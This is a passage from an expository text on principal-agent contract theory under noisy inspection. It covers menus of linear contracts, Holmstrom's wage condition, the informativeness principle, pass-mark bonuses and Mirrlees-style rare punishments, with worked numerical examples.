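If the principal knows the variance of the error, she may not need a menu. For any unbiased error with variance σ², s²/2 averages x²/2 + σ²/2. In the quality example the variance is 1, so the buyer can apply T to the reading and subtract 0.5. The supplier with a skill of 3 then receives 1.5 or 7.5, which happen to be the same payments as under his tangent.

With other errors, the two contracts' payments differ but their averages are still equal. Suppose the reading is exact three quarters of the time and otherwise two too high or two too low, with equal probability, so the variance is still 1. If the true outcome is 3, the possible readings are 1, 3 and 5. The tangent pays −1.5, 4.5 and 10.5 for these readings, while the corrected quadratic pays 0, 4 and 12, and both average 4.5.

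In this case, the principal gains nothing by letting the agent choose from a menu of contracts. Melumad and Reichelstein (1989), in *Value of Communication in Agencies*, studied more generally when such a menu helps a principal whose agent has private information. They found conditions under which a single contract based on a jointly observed outcome does just as well, and other cases in which a menu lets the principal provide more efficient incentives.

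The buyer still has a reason to prefer the menu, because she might be wrong about the variance. If it is 4 when she thinks it is 1, the quadratic schedule overpays every supplier by 1.5. This doesn't affect the quality they provide, because the excess is the same at every quality level. But if high quality is harder to measure than low quality, the excess grows with x, and suppliers will provide more quality than she wanted to pay for. Neither problem arises with the tangents in the menu.

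### When the ideal schedule is not convex

Tangents fail if the ideal schedule gets flatter as x rises. Consider T(x) = 4x − x²/2, for x up to 4. The tangent at x = 1 is 3x + 0.5, and the tangent at x = 3 is x + 4.5. A supplier who is meant to choose x = 3 should receive 7.5. If he takes the first line and still provides a quality of 3, he gets 9.5. The tangents lie above the curve, so each supplier can earn more than the buyer intended by taking a line meant for someone else.

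Caillaud and colleagues describe the same problem geometrically in their 1987 survey. An indifference curve joins the combinations of action and payment that the agent likes equally. Each line must touch the agent's indifference curve at the intended choice, so that an agent on the right line makes that choice. In addition, none of the lines may offer him anything he likes better.

In the procurement example, the schedule is convex because firms with lower innate costs should make more effort and therefore bear a larger share of their costs, which is not always the case. If innate costs cluster around 101 and 108, the government loses little by asking for low effort from the few firms near 105, and it reduces the profit it has to leave to all the firms below them. It will want more effort from the many firms near 108. The ideal share then falls and rises again as innate cost increases, so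 the schedule is no longer convex. Garrett rules this out by assuming that the ratio F(θ)/f(θ) increases with θ, where F is the proportion of firms with innate costs below θ and f is the density of firms at θ. Many other procurement models use the same assumption.

*On the Optimality of Menus of Linear Contracts* (Rogerson, 1987) worked out in detail the conditions under which such menus are optimal. According to *Menus of Linear Contracts in Procurement with Type-Dependent Reservation Utility* (Evans, 2010), research by Rogerson, by Melumad and Reichelstein, and by McAfee and McMillan established that these menus are not optimal in general. Evans quotes Laffont and Tirole's own 1993 warning that economists "should not consider the linearity result as a general rule".

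Evans adds another way for the result to fail. An efficient firm often has better alternatives to the contract, but most models assume that every firm would earn the same if it refused. In one of his examples, a drug company can supply the Australian government's subsidized market or sell privately. The government has to match what the company would earn elsewhere, so a high-cost company may want to pose as a low-cost one to get more compensation. Evans finds that a menu of lines still works if the company's outside profit, as a function of its innate cost, meets a convexity condition. If outside profit is concave in innate cost, a menu of lines cannot reproduce the best contract, although a best contract may still exist.

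Quadratic schedules can help when linear ones fail. For the concave schedule above, the buyer can pay 4s − s²/2 + 0.5 for a reading of s when the variance is 1. A supplier who provides a quality of 3 then gets 6.5 or 8.5, which averages 7.5. For a more complicated schedule, the buyer can offer a menu of parabolas instead of lines. Each parabola touches the schedule at one point and bends downward sharply enough to stay below it everywhere else, and the buyer adds back the amount that the error takes off on average. The supplier then has no reason to choose a parabola meant for someone else. However, a sharply bent parabola imposes large deductions when the reading is far from the target, even if only the inspector is at fault.

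### Bias, negative payments and risk

A menu of lines is more sensitive to bias than a single line. If readings are one unit too high on average, a single linear contract overpays by a constant amount but doesn't change incentives. With a menu, a supplier who knows about the bias also has a reason to choose a steeper line, because the extra unit earns him more there. In the quality example, the supplier with a skill of 3 would provide a quality of about 3.8 and collect about 11.5 instead of 4.5, if the menu included lines that steep. A buyer who knows the bias can subtract it from the reading before paying.

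Limited liability is a more serious obstacle. A supplier with a skill of 1 chooses the line x − 0.5 and provides a quality of 1. If the reading is 2, he gets 1.5, but if it is 0, he must pay the buyer 0.5. The buyer cannot fix this by raising that line alone, because suppliers with a skill of 2 would switch to it. Raising every line by 0.5 leaves all suppliers' choices unchanged, and the supplier with a skill of 1 then gets either 0 or 2, an average of 1.

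But under the steeper lines, suppliers still owe the buyer money at low readings. On the line 2x − 2, now raised to 2x − 1.5, a supplier would owe 1.5 at a reading of 0. If the buyer cannot collect this and pays nothing instead, the supplier with a skill of 1 will take the steeper line. He can keep providing a quality of 1 and get either 0 or 2.5, an average of 1.25. He benefits from the error because he keeps the gains from high readings and doesn't bear the losses from low ones. To rule out a negative payment on the line 3x − 4.5 at a reading of 0, the buyer would have to add 4.5 to every line, which would double what she pays a supplier with a skill of 3.

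Laffont and Tirole avoid this difficulty because their firm only has to expect to do at least as well as it would by refusing the contract. Carroll and Meng (2016), in *Robust Contracting with Additive Noise*, point out that neither their model nor McAfee and McMillan's includes limited liability. With limited liability, the best contract may give the agent no choice of incentives. In *Optimal Procurement Contract with Cost Overruns*, a firm with limited liability knows its own efficiency, and its project either stays on budget or overruns. Staying on budget is only a noisy signal of effort. The buyer does best by offering every type of firm the same incentive scheme. Gottlieb and Moreira (2022) study when a single contract is optimal in a more general model that also combines private information, hidden effort and limited liability.

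The tangent argument also requires the agent to care only about his average pay. On a line with slope k, an error with standard deviation σ gives his pay a standard deviation of kσ, so a risk-averse agent will tend to prefer a flatter line than the one meant for him. Laffont and Tirole found that their result does not hold in general for a risk-averse firm. Evans also cites a 1988 paper by David Baron and David Besanko in which a risk-averse firm should bear a smaller share of its costs when the uncertainty comes from production than when it comes from accounting.

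## What changes when the agent dislikes risk?

If the agent cares only about his average pay and the principal can fine him, inspection errors cost her nothing. An agent who dislikes risk wants compensation for the uncertainty that the errors add to his pay.

The strict inspector, who fails half of all good projects but never passes a bad one, does not raise the average pay needed to motivate a risk-neutral agent. Suppose instead that the agent's utility is the square root of his pay, and that working lowers his utility by 1.2 units. Working still raises the probability of a good project from 0.2 to 0.8. Under perfect inspection, a bonus of 4 is enough, since it gives him 2 units of utility and working raises his chance of getting it by 0.6. Under the strict inspector, working raises that chance by only 0.3, so the bonus has to give him 4 units of utility, which takes a payment of 16. The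 agent is no better off, but his average pay doubles from 3.2 to 6.4.

When there are more than two possible readings, the principal also has to decide how to spread the risk across them.

### The condition for the best wage

In 1979 Holmstrom derived a condition that the best wage has to meet at every reading. If the principal is risk neutral and the agent chooses his level of effort a, it is:

1/u′(w) = λ + μ · (f_a / f).

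Here f is the probability density of the reading, not the false pass rate of the earlier sections. Its derivative f_a is how fast that density changes as effort rises. The agent's utility from a wage of w is u(w), so u′(w) is the utility he gets from one more dollar. The left side is therefore what it costs the principal to give him one more unit of utility. For a risk-averse agent this cost increases with his wage, so a larger right side means higher pay.

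The first term, λ, comes from the requirement that the agent accept the contract. If the principal could see the agent's effort, this would be the only term, and the agent would get the same wage at every reading. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare call the general form of this result the Borch rule, which says that the ratio of the two parties' marginal utilities is the same in every outcome. Under this rule, the principal bears all the risk when only the agent dislikes it.

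The multiplier μ measures how much the principal would gain if the agent were slightly easier to motivate. Holmstrom proved that μ is positive if more effort tends to improve results, so even under the best contract, the principal would like the agent to work harder than he does.

The ratio f_a/f, the likelihood ratio for a small change in effort, is the proportional change in the probability of a reading when the agent works slightly harder. If one more unit of effort makes a reading 5 percent more likely, the ratio is 0.05. It is negative for readings that effort makes less likely. The agent earns more than the flat wage at readings that suggest hard work and less at readings that suggest low effort, and pay differs more from the flat wage when the evidence is stronger.

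Holmström later described this as surprising, because the best wage depends on the readings as if the principal were using them to judge how hard the agent had worked, even though she knows what the contract will lead him to do before any reading arrives.

### When the condition gives a straight line

The shape of the wage depends on the agent's utility and the distribution of readings. If his utility is the logarithm of his pay, then 1/u′(w) is w, and the wage is affine in the reading whenever f_a/f is also affine in it. This holds, for example, when the reading s is a machine's running time, exponentially distributed with mean a, where the ratio is (s − a)/a², or a count of successes, Poisson distributed with mean a, where the ratio is s/a − 1.

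A different utility function bends the line. Holmstrom's example is a repairman whose effort determines how long a machine runs on average. His utility is 2√w, his effort costs him a², and the running time is exponential. With λ equal to one half, the machine runs for half a unit of time on average and his best wage is:

w = (1/4 + s/2)².

The agent gets 1/16 if the machine breaks down at once, 1/4 if it lasts the average time and about 1.56 if it lasts four times as long. His pay rises faster the longer the machine runs, even though he dislikes risk. If the principal could see his effort, she would pay him a flat 1/4 and have him work twice as hard. Holmstrom notes that other examples produce concave, linear or two-peaked pay schedules.

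Inspection errors can bend the schedule too. Suppose an agent has logarithmic utility and the readings are normally distributed around his effort of 50, with a standard deviation of 10. If λ is 50 and μ is 100, the wage equals the reading. Now suppose that one inspection in ten goes completely wrong, for instance because the inspector opens the wrong file, and gives a random number between 0 and 100. Keeping λ and μ the same to show only the change in shape, the wages are:

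| Reading | Wage with no mix-ups | Wage with one mix-up in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 60 | 60 | 59.6 |
| 70 | 70 | 66.6 |
| 80 | 80 | 58.6 |
| 90 | 90 | 50.5 |

A reading of 90 is four standard deviations above what the agent's effort would normally produce, so it almost certainly comes from a mix-up and should earn almost no bonus. A reading of 80 should earn less than a reading of 70. Holmström finds a similar dip in the bonus when the distribution of results has two humps, one for good times and one for bad, because a fairly high result may suggest that times were good and the agent slacked off. If the agent could destroy output, he would lower an 80 to a 70, so the principal would have to choose a bonus schedule that never falls as output rises.

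Even without mix-ups, the straight line in the table fails for readings below zero. These are extremely rare but possible, and they would require a negative wage, for which logarithmic utility isn't defined. No choice of λ and μ fixes this, because f_a/f has no lower limit under normal noise. James Mirrlees showed that with normal noise the principal can instead punish very low readings severely, and so come as close as she likes to the result she would get if she could see effort.

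The condition therefore gives a linear contract only for particular combinations of utility and noise. Holmström argues that the condition cannot explain why so many trades use piece rates, since likelihood ratios are unlikely to be similar across those trades.

### When another reading is worth having

The same condition determines which information a contract should use. Suppose the principal already sees one reading and could add a second. Holmstrom proved that the second reading can make both parties better off if and only if it carries information about the agent's effort that the first doesn't. Economists call this the informativeness principle. Steven Shavell independently reached a similar result.

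If the principal gets the second reading for free, she gains by letting pay depend on it at least slightly, however noisy it is. When pay depends on it very slightly, the agent needs almost no compensation for the added risk, because people are nearly neutral towards very small gambles. The gain in incentives is small too, but as the dependence shrinks, the gain falls more slowly than the compensation.

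A principal who can see the true outcome has no use for a noisy inspection of it, because the inspector's errors contain no information about effort. But if she sees only the inspector's reading, anything that helps her estimate the error is valuable, even though the agent has no control over it.

Holmstrom extends the repairman example to a machine that can also break down because of a component the repairman doesn't service. If the principal can tell that this other component caused the failure, she should pay him as if the machine had run longer by the average life of the component he does service. If that average is 10 months and the other component fails after 6 months, she should pay him as if his own had failed after 16.

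Such adjustments can be abrupt. Harris and Raviv found that when the principal sees the payoff and also monitors the agent's effort, the best contract pays the agent according to a schedule if his effort looks acceptable, and otherwise pays him a lower fixed amount or dismisses him. Holmstrom objected that their monitors are unusually powerful, because any shirking has some chance of producing a reading that proves it. A principal with such a monitor can do almost as well as one who sees effort directly.

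Holmstrom also warned that the informativeness principle can fail when the principal is limited to certain kinds of contract, such as linear ones. For example, a second reading might average zero whatever the agent does but vary more widely if he shirks, with an error independent of the first reading's. This second reading is informative, but a linear contract can't use it because its average doesn't depend on effort. A contract that penalizes readings far from zero in either direction could use it.

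Limited liability can have the same effect. *The Informativeness Principle Under Limited Liability* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb, 2014) shows this with an example in which both parties are risk neutral. The agent's effort costs him 1. Output is high or low, and it comes with a second signal that is 1 or 0.

| Output and signal | Probability if he works | Probability if he shirks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
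| High, 1 | 1/3 | 1/8 | 8/3 |
| High, 0 | 1/3 | 1/8 | 8/3 |
| Low, 1 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Low, 0 | 1/6 | 1/4 | 2/3 |

When output is low, a signal of 1 is stronger evidence of shirking than a signal of 0. The principal would like to punish the agent more severely after a 1, but the agent already gets nothing for low output. When output is high, the signal gives no information about effort. The principal can therefore pay 2.4 for high output and ignore the signal. In a second example, a risk-averse agent should get 4 for high output and nothing for low, again regardless of the signal.

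With limited liability, a second inspection is therefore more useful after a pass than after a fail. In the earlier pass-or-fail example with risk-neutral parties, t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, the agent gets a bonus of 25 for a pass, and average pay is 18.5. Suppose a second inspector with the same error rates independently checks every project that passes, and the principal pays only if it passes again. A good project then has a 0.81 chance of earning the bonus and a bad one a 0.01 chance. The bonus is still 25, but average pay falls to 16.25, close to the 16 she would pay under perfect verification. Rechecking failed projects would not save her any money because she already pays nothing for them.

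### Why a steady flow of results favors a straight line

*Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1987) gave a better explanation for linear pay by allowing the agent more choices. In its model, the agent works over many periods and can adjust his effort as results come in.

A salesperson who gets a bonus for reaching a monthly target has little reason to keep trying if she is far short of it near the end of the month, and she may delay sales to get a head start on the next month. She may do the same if she has already reached the target. A fixed commission on each sale avoids this, because her reward for the next sale doesn't depend on how many she has already made.

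Linear pay is attractive because it avoids this kind of gaming, but proving that it is optimal takes further assumptions. In a simple version of the model, the agent makes either one sale or none in each period, and the principal can base the agent's pay on the full record of when sales took place. The agent has constant absolute risk aversion, meaning that his attitude to a given gamble doesn't depend on his wealth. His utility from an amount of money m is −e^(−rm), where r measures how strongly he dislikes risk. His effort costs him money or its equivalent.

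In the last period, the agent's past earnings are part of his wealth. Since wealth doesn't affect his attitude to risk, the best way to motivate him is the same however much he has sold. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier period in turn. If conditions don't change, the best bonus per sale is the same in every period, so his total pay is a fixed sum plus that bonus times the number of sales.

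Holmstrom and Milgrom obtain the same result in continuous time. The agent controls the rate at which the outcome drifts upward, and many small random shocks push it up or down. The final total is normally distributed around his effort, as in the case Mirrlees studied, but the best contract is now linear in the total, with a fixed payment added.

With more than two possible results per period, the contract is linear in the number of periods with each result, but not necessarily in the total. Suppose a salesperson can sell zero, one or two units a week, and the best weekly payments are 0, 3 and 4. She then earns 6 for two weeks with one sale each, but only 4 for one week with no sales and one with two, although she sells two units in both cases. Hellwig and Schmidt (2001) point out this distinction in *Discrete-Time Approximations of the Holmström-Milgrom Brownian-Motion Model of Intertemporal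 Incentive Provision*, and show that pay that is linear in total profits is nearly optimal if periods are short, the principal sees only the final total, and the agent can secretly destroy profits.

Inspection errors fit this model if they also build up gradually. Suppose an inspector checks every delivery as it arrives, makes independent errors of the same typical size throughout, and tells the agent each result. The errors are then another source of small shocks, and linear pay remains optimal. If each check is pass-or-fail, the principal should pay a fixed sum plus the same bonus for every pass. She should vary the bonus if the inspector becomes stricter or more careless over time.

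A single appraisal at the end of the year doesn't meet these conditions. Its error arrives all at once, after the agent has made his last decision, so the principal can use a curved schedule without encouraging the agent to change his effort in response to the error.

To see how much this can save her, suppose that the agent chooses his effort once and all the noise comes from one normally distributed appraisal error with variance σ². If a linear contract rewards each extra unit of effort with θ, the agent needs ½rσ²θ² in compensation for risk. The best quadratic schedule with the same incentive requires only:

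ln(1 + r²σ²θ²) / (2r),

which is always less. If r is 1, σ² is 0.25 and θ is 0.8, the cost of risk falls from 0.080 to 0.074, or by about 7 percent. When rσθ is 1, it falls by 31 percent. The quadratic schedule bends downward, so it penalizes a low reading more than it rewards an equally high one. The penalties are effective because they take money from the agent when he values it most.

In practice, the agent often sees most of his luck during the year, and only the appraisal error comes at the end. A slightly concave schedule is still better than a linear one, but the principal loses little by using a linear schedule if the appraisal error is small compared with the earlier shocks.

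### How steep should the line be?

A principal who uses a contract of the form α + βs has to choose the slope β. Georgiadis, in *Moral Hazard*, derives the standard answer when the reading s equals effort a plus a normal error with variance σ², and effort costs the agent ca²/2.

Under constant absolute risk aversion and normal noise, the agent values his contract at his average pay, minus the cost of his effort, minus a charge for risk:

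α + βa − ca²/2 − ½rβ²σ².

One more unit of effort earns the agent β and costs him ca, so he chooses a = β/c. The noise affects this choice only through the slope β.

The principal sets the fixed payment α so that the agent is just willing to accept. She therefore keeps whatever surplus the contract creates, which is the value of the effort minus the costs of effort and risk:

β/c − β²/(2c) − ½rβ²σ².

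Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives 1/c − β/c − rβσ² = 0, so the best slope is:

β = 1 / (1 + rcσ²).

The optimal slope of the contract is 1 if the agent doesn't mind risk or there is no noise. It falls if the agent becomes more risk averse or the noise increases. It also falls if the cost of effort rises more steeply, because the agent then responds less to incentives.

When an agent is paid according to an inspection, σ² is the variance of luck plus the variance of inspection error, if the two are independent. If rcσ² is 0.25 under perfect verification, the best slope is 0.8. If the inspector adds an error with the same variance as luck, rcσ² doubles to 0.5 and the best slope falls to 0.67. With c equal to 1, the principal keeps 0.4 under perfect verification and 0.33 with inspection error, compared with 0.5 if she could see effort.

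With a slope of 0.8, an agent whose alternative is worth zero will accept a fixed payment α of −0.24, which means he pays to take the job. Limited liability would rule this out, along with the negative payments that normally distributed noise can produce.

### When the reading responds too weakly

Readings can also be uninformative because they barely move when the agent works harder. Suppose the average reading rises by g, the gain, for each unit of effort, while the error still has variance σ². The agent now earns gβ for another unit of effort, so he chooses a = gβ/c. The surplus is:

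gβ/c − g²β²/(2c) − ½rβ²σ²,

and the best slope is:

β = g / (g² + rcσ²).

The table uses rcσ² = 0.25 and c = 1.

| Gain | Best slope | Effective incentive (gain × slope) | Principal keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

As the gain g falls from 1 to 0.5, the principal makes the contract steeper to compensate for the weak response, as she would with a risk-neutral agent. But a steeper contract also magnifies the effect of the error on the agent's pay. As the gain falls further, protecting the agent from this risk matters more than correcting for the weak response, so the principal lowers the slope. The slope peaks where g equals the square root of rcσ², which is 0.5 here.

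The effective incentive, which is what the agent earns for another unit of effort, falls throughout. Dividing the reading by g makes it move one for one with effort again, but it also divides the error by g, so the error's variance becomes σ²/g². A weak gain is therefore equivalent to extra noise, and the principal responds by weakening the reward for effort.

A contract's slope alone doesn't show how strong its incentives are. If an inspector reports every result at half its size, this halves both the gain and the standard deviation of the error. The best slope then doubles from 0.8 to 1.6, but the agent's incentives and risk don't change.

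Both formulas depend on quadratic effort costs, normal noise and linear pay. In *Scalable Principal-Agent Contract Design via Gradient-Based Optimization*, Galanti and colleagues develop a numerical method that reproduces the standard solution and can also handle cases without a simple formula, such as pay that follows an S-shaped curve.

### Combining two inspections

A principal with two readings should give more weight to the one that responds more strongly to effort and has less noise. Rajiv Banker and Srikant Datar showed in 1989 how these weights depend on each measure's sensitivity and precision. If the errors are independent, the weights in the model above are proportional to gain divided by variance:

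β₁/β₂ = (g₁/σ₁²) / (g₂/σ₂²).

The principal wants to provide a given incentive while imposing as little risk as possible on the agent. Raising the slope on a reading by one unit adds g to the incentive and increases the cost of risk in proportion to that slope times the reading's variance. She should adjust the two slopes until the extra cost per unit of incentive is the same for both.

For example, let r and c both equal 1, and suppose the first reading has a gain of 1 and a variance of 0.25. With only this reading, the best slope is 0.8. Adding a second reading with the same gain but twice the variance changes the best slopes to 0.57 and 0.29 and raises the effective incentive to 0.86. If the second reading instead has the same variance but half the gain, the slopes are 0.67 and 0.33 and the effective incentive is 0.83. The second reading gets half the weight of the first in both cases,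 but the noisier second reading is more useful because it responds fully to effort.

When the errors are correlated, even a reading that doesn't depend on effort can be useful. Suppose the inspector also examines a reference sample whose quality the principal knows. His error on the sample has the same variance as the noise in the agent's reading, and a correlation of 0.8 with it. The principal should subtract 0.8 times the error on the sample from the agent's reading. This removes 64 percent of the noise variance and raises the best slope from 0.8 to 0.92.

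The agent's pay then depends partly on something he can't influence, which seems to violate the accounting rule that people should answer only for what they control. Holmström argues that the rule should be to use the most informative measure available. Comparing colleagues who face the same market conditions works the same way, though he warns that it can discourage them from cooperating.

### When better measurement weakens incentives

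In the linear model, more precise readings always lead the principal to offer stronger incentives. *Does Improved Information Improve Incentives?* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb, 2017) shows that the reverse can happen under limited liability. In the paper's main model, both parties are risk neutral and the principal's payoff must never fall as output rises. The best contract then pays the agent nothing for output up to a threshold and all of the output above it, like a stock option.

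Suppose the agent's effort produces an average reading of 100 and his threshold is 110. Another unit of effort earns him something only if the reading is above 110. With normal noise and a standard deviation of 20, this happens 31 percent of the time, so he expects to earn 0.31 for the extra unit. If the standard deviation falls to 10, he expects to earn only 0.16, because the reading is less likely to exceed the threshold. With a threshold of 90, the same reduction in noise raises his expected reward from 0.69 to 0.84.

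Chaigneau and colleagues find that the same effect can occur with a risk-averse agent. The effect depends on limited liability, since there would be no threshold if the principal could pay the agent less than zero. Better inspection still helps the principal by making the option cheaper to provide, but the agent may work less if his target is high and she doesn't lower it.

### Does noisier measurement go with weaker incentives in practice?

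The formula 1/(1 + rcσ²) implies that people in riskier jobs should have weaker incentives, other things being equal. Prendergast (2002), in *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives*, reviewed the evidence and found little support for this. Of eleven studies of employee incentives, ten of which covered only executives, three found weaker incentives where risk was higher, three found stronger ones, and five found no significant relationship. In all three studies of sharecropping, farmers kept a larger share of the crop when yields or profits were more variable. Companies were also more likely to franchise outlets in riskier markets, and franchisees have stronger incentives than managers of company-owned outlets.

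Prendergast argues that firms give employees more freedom when they don't know what the employees should be doing. A construction company that knows Canada well can tell its project manager there what to do, check that he does it, and pay him mostly a salary. In Armenia, where it has little experience, the company leaves decisions to the manager and ties his pay to the project's profits. Managers of riskier projects then have stronger incentives, even if all the managers dislike risk.

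This explanation doesn't apply in the same way to inspection errors, because an unreliable appraiser makes output harder to measure but doesn't make it less clear what the employee should do. Prendergast notes that incentives may weaken with uncertainty if performance measures are also easier to manipulate in uncertain settings. He expects incentives to strengthen with uncertainty mainly where output is easy to measure, as in sharecropping and franchising.

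Most of the studies he reviews measure the volatility of results, such as share returns or crop yields, so they provide little evidence about inspection error. One exception is a 1997 study of executives by Christopher Ittner, David Larcker and Madhav Rajan, who used the correlation between a company's accounting and financial returns as a measure of noise. A simple regression showed weaker incentives where the performance measure was noisier, but none of their noise measures had a significant effect once they accounted for firms choosing their contracts.

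Risk aversion is also hard to hold constant in field studies. If less risk-averse people take the riskier jobs, r falls as σ² rises, and the slope may not change even if every firm follows the formula.

Experimenters can avoid this problem by setting the amount of noise themselves. Corgnet and Hernán-González, in *Revisiting the Trade-off Between Risk and Incentives*, set up a laboratory workplace where some participants, the principals, chose the pay of others, the agents. When the link between effort and output was noisier, the principals lowered performance pay and raised fixed pay, as the formula implies they should. But the agents produced substantially more in the noisier setting, despite their weaker incentives. In the linear model they would have produced less, since effort depends only on the slope and the cost of effort.

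One possible reason is that people don't treat probabilities as the model assumes. In *Incentive contracts when agents distort probabilities*, González-Jiménez (2021) tested contracts that deliberately exposed participants to a lot of risk by focusing on small probabilities. Participants performed better under these contracts than under traditional ones. An agent who overestimates a small chance of a large payment may work harder for it than for a steadier reward with the same average. For such an agent, the slope formula's charge for risk could be too high, and a principal who weakened the incentives because of a noisy inspection could lose effort unnecessarily.

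## When does a pass mark beat a proportional reward?

A principal who knows all the probabilities can often do better than paying a fixed share of the reading. If the agent is risk neutral, has limited liability, and can only work or shirk, the principal's cheapest contract pays a bonus for one reading and nothing for any other.

### Why all the pay goes on one reading

Suppose work costs the agent 12 and an inspection gives a reading of 0, 1 or 2. The likelihood ratio in the last column is the probability of the reading if he works divided by its probability if he shirks.

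| Reading | Probability if he works | Probability if he shirks | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.5 |

The principal chooses three payments, none of them negative, to minimize what she expects to pay an agent who works:

0.2w₀ + 0.3w₁ + 0.5w₂.

He will work only if this is at least 12 more than a shirker would get, which simplifies to:

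0.3w₂ − 0.3w₀ ≥ 12.

Both expressions are linear in the payments, so this is a linear program. Paying for a 0 would make shirking more attractive. Paying for a 1 costs money without affecting the agent's choice, because a 1 is equally likely whether or not the agent works. The principal should therefore pay only for a 2. The bonus has to be 40, and an agent who works gets a 2 half the time, so the bonus costs the principal 20 on average.

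The linear contract costs 26. The average reading is 1.3 if the agent works and 0.7 if he shirks, so the slope has to be 12/0.6, or 20. Like the pass-mark contract, it pays 40 for a reading of 2, but it also pays 20 for a reading of 1, which adds 6 to the expected cost.

More generally, if a reading has probability p under work and q under shirking, each unit of pay for that reading costs the principal p on average when the agent works and adds p − q to the agent's incentive. The cost per unit of incentive is therefore p/(p − q), or L/(L − 1), where L = p/q is the likelihood ratio. This cost falls as L rises, so the principal should put all the pay on the reading with the highest ratio. If work costs the agent c, the principal pays cL/(L − 1) on average and the agent's rent is c/(L − 1). Here the average payment is 20 and the rent is 8.

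Dütting and colleagues give the linear program for any number of actions, along with its dual. The dual is a companion problem whose solution proves that no cheaper contract exists. In this example, the solution to the dual is the highest price λ per unit of incentive for which λ(p − q) is at most p for every reading. The reading of 2 limits λ to 5/3, and 12 units of incentive at that price cost 20.

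Now suppose the inspector loses half the files and makes up a reading for each lost file, choosing 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability. Working rather than shirking then changes the probability of each reading by half as much, so the payments in both contracts have to double.

| | Bonus for a 2 | Expected cost | Linear slope | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No files lost | 40 | 20 | 20 | 26 |
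| Half the files lost | 80 | 33.3 | 40 | 46 |

The expected costs don't quite double, because a worker now gets a 2 only 42 percent of the time. The gap between the contracts grows from 6 to 12.7, because the linear contract now pays 40 for a reading of 1, which is still equally likely with or without effort. If the inspector lost three quarters of the files, the pass mark would cost 60 and the linear contract 86.

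A single bonus is enough here because the agent has only one alternative. Each additional action adds a constraint to the linear program, and Dütting and colleagues show that with n actions the best contract needs at most n − 1 positive payments. These payments don't always rise with the outcome. In the first section's example with four actions, the agent earned less for the best outcomes than for a middling one.

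No payment scheme can get the agent to choose an action if he can produce each reading with the same probability, at a lower average cost, by randomizing among his other actions. For example, suppose he passes an inspection with probability 0.2 if he shirks, 0.5 with moderate effort and 0.8 with high effort, at costs of 0, 7 and 12. Tossing a coin between shirking and high effort also gives him a 0.5 chance of passing, at an average cost of 6, so no bonus for passing will make him choose moderate effort. A more detailed inspection might allow the principal to induce it.

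### How strict should the pass mark be?

When many readings are possible, the principal has to decide which ones count as a pass. This resembles a statistical test of whether the agent worked. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the best test for a given false pass rate passes every reading whose likelihood ratio is above some threshold. *Moral Hazard in LTI Dynamics* (2026) uses the lemma to find the best pass region for a bonus contract.

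The best test is very strict when the agent is risk-neutral and has limited liability. Suppose the reading is normally distributed with a mean of 50 if the agent works and 40 if he shirks, and a standard deviation of 10 in both cases. As before, his cost of effort is 12.

| Pass mark | Worker passes | Shirker passes | Bonus | Expected pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 69% | 31% | 31 | 21.7 |
| 60 | 16% | 2.3% | 88 | 14.0 |
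| 80 | 0.13% | 0.003% | 9,100 | 12.3 |

A linear contract would need a slope of 1.2 and cost 60. With a pass mark, the principal can bring the expected cost as close to 12 as she likes by raising the mark and paying a larger bonus less often. No pass mark is best, because a higher one is always slightly cheaper.

By this point the agent's pay is a large but unlikely reward, which would be worth little to someone who dislikes risk. For a risk-averse agent, the principal can instead combine a steady wage with a very rare punishment.

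### Mirrlees's rare punishment

Suppose the readings are the same, but the agent's utility is the logarithm of his wage, minus 1 if he works. If the principal could see his effort, she would pay him a fixed wage that just compensated him for working. When she can't, she can pay slightly more than that wage unless the reading falls below a very low cutoff, and almost nothing if it does. Logarithmic utility falls without limit as the wage approaches zero, so she can make the punishment as severe as she wants.

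| Cutoff | Worker falls below it | Shirker falls below it | Utility lost when punished | Expected pay above the ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.13% | 2.3% | 47 | 6.4% |
| 10 | 0.003% | 0.13% | 759 | 2.4% |
| 0 | 0.00003% | 0.003% | 31,900 | 0.9% |

The scheme works because lowering the cutoff raises a shirker's risk of punishment relative to a worker's. A shirker is 17 times as likely as a worker to fall below a cutoff of 20, and 110 times as likely to fall below a cutoff of 0. As the cutoff falls, a punishment just severe enough to deter shirking therefore reduces a worker's expected utility by less, and the principal needs to compensate him less.

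*The Theory of Moral Hazard and Unobservable Behaviour* (Mirrlees, 1999) gives conditions under which contracts based on observable outcomes can come arbitrarily close to the ideal. In his lecture notes *Module 4*, Georgiadis calls this kind of contract, which sets a cutoff for output, the "shoot-the-agent" contract and points out that it beats the best linear contract in the standard model with normal noise. He warns that this result depends crucially on the noise being normal, and that an agent who can watch his output accumulate will stop working once it passes the cutoff.

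The tails of the noise matter because the likelihood ratio has to become extreme at very low readings. It doesn't under Laplace noise, which has fatter tails than normal noise. With the same standard deviation of 10, a shirker is at most 4.1 times as likely as a worker to fall below the cutoff, so the principal's normal wage has to be 38 percent above the ideal wage, however low she sets the cutoff.

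Occasional gross errors do more damage. Suppose one inspection in ten produces a random number between 0 and 100, like the mix-ups in the previous section. Very low readings are then mostly inspection errors, so with a cutoff of 10, the worker's chance of punishment is about 1.0 percent and the shirker's is 1.1 percent. A punishment severe enough to deter shirking would give the worker an expected loss of about 8.5 units of utility, although the work itself reduces his utility by only 1.

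The punishment also has to be practically unlimited. At a cutoff of 20, it lowers the wage to less than a billionth of a billionth of its normal level. If the agent can lose at most 5 units of utility, which already means losing over 99 percent of his wage, the cutoff must be at least about 33. At that cutoff, the agent faces punishment 4.6 percent of the time, and the principal pays 20 percent more than the ideal.

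### When the principal has plenty of data

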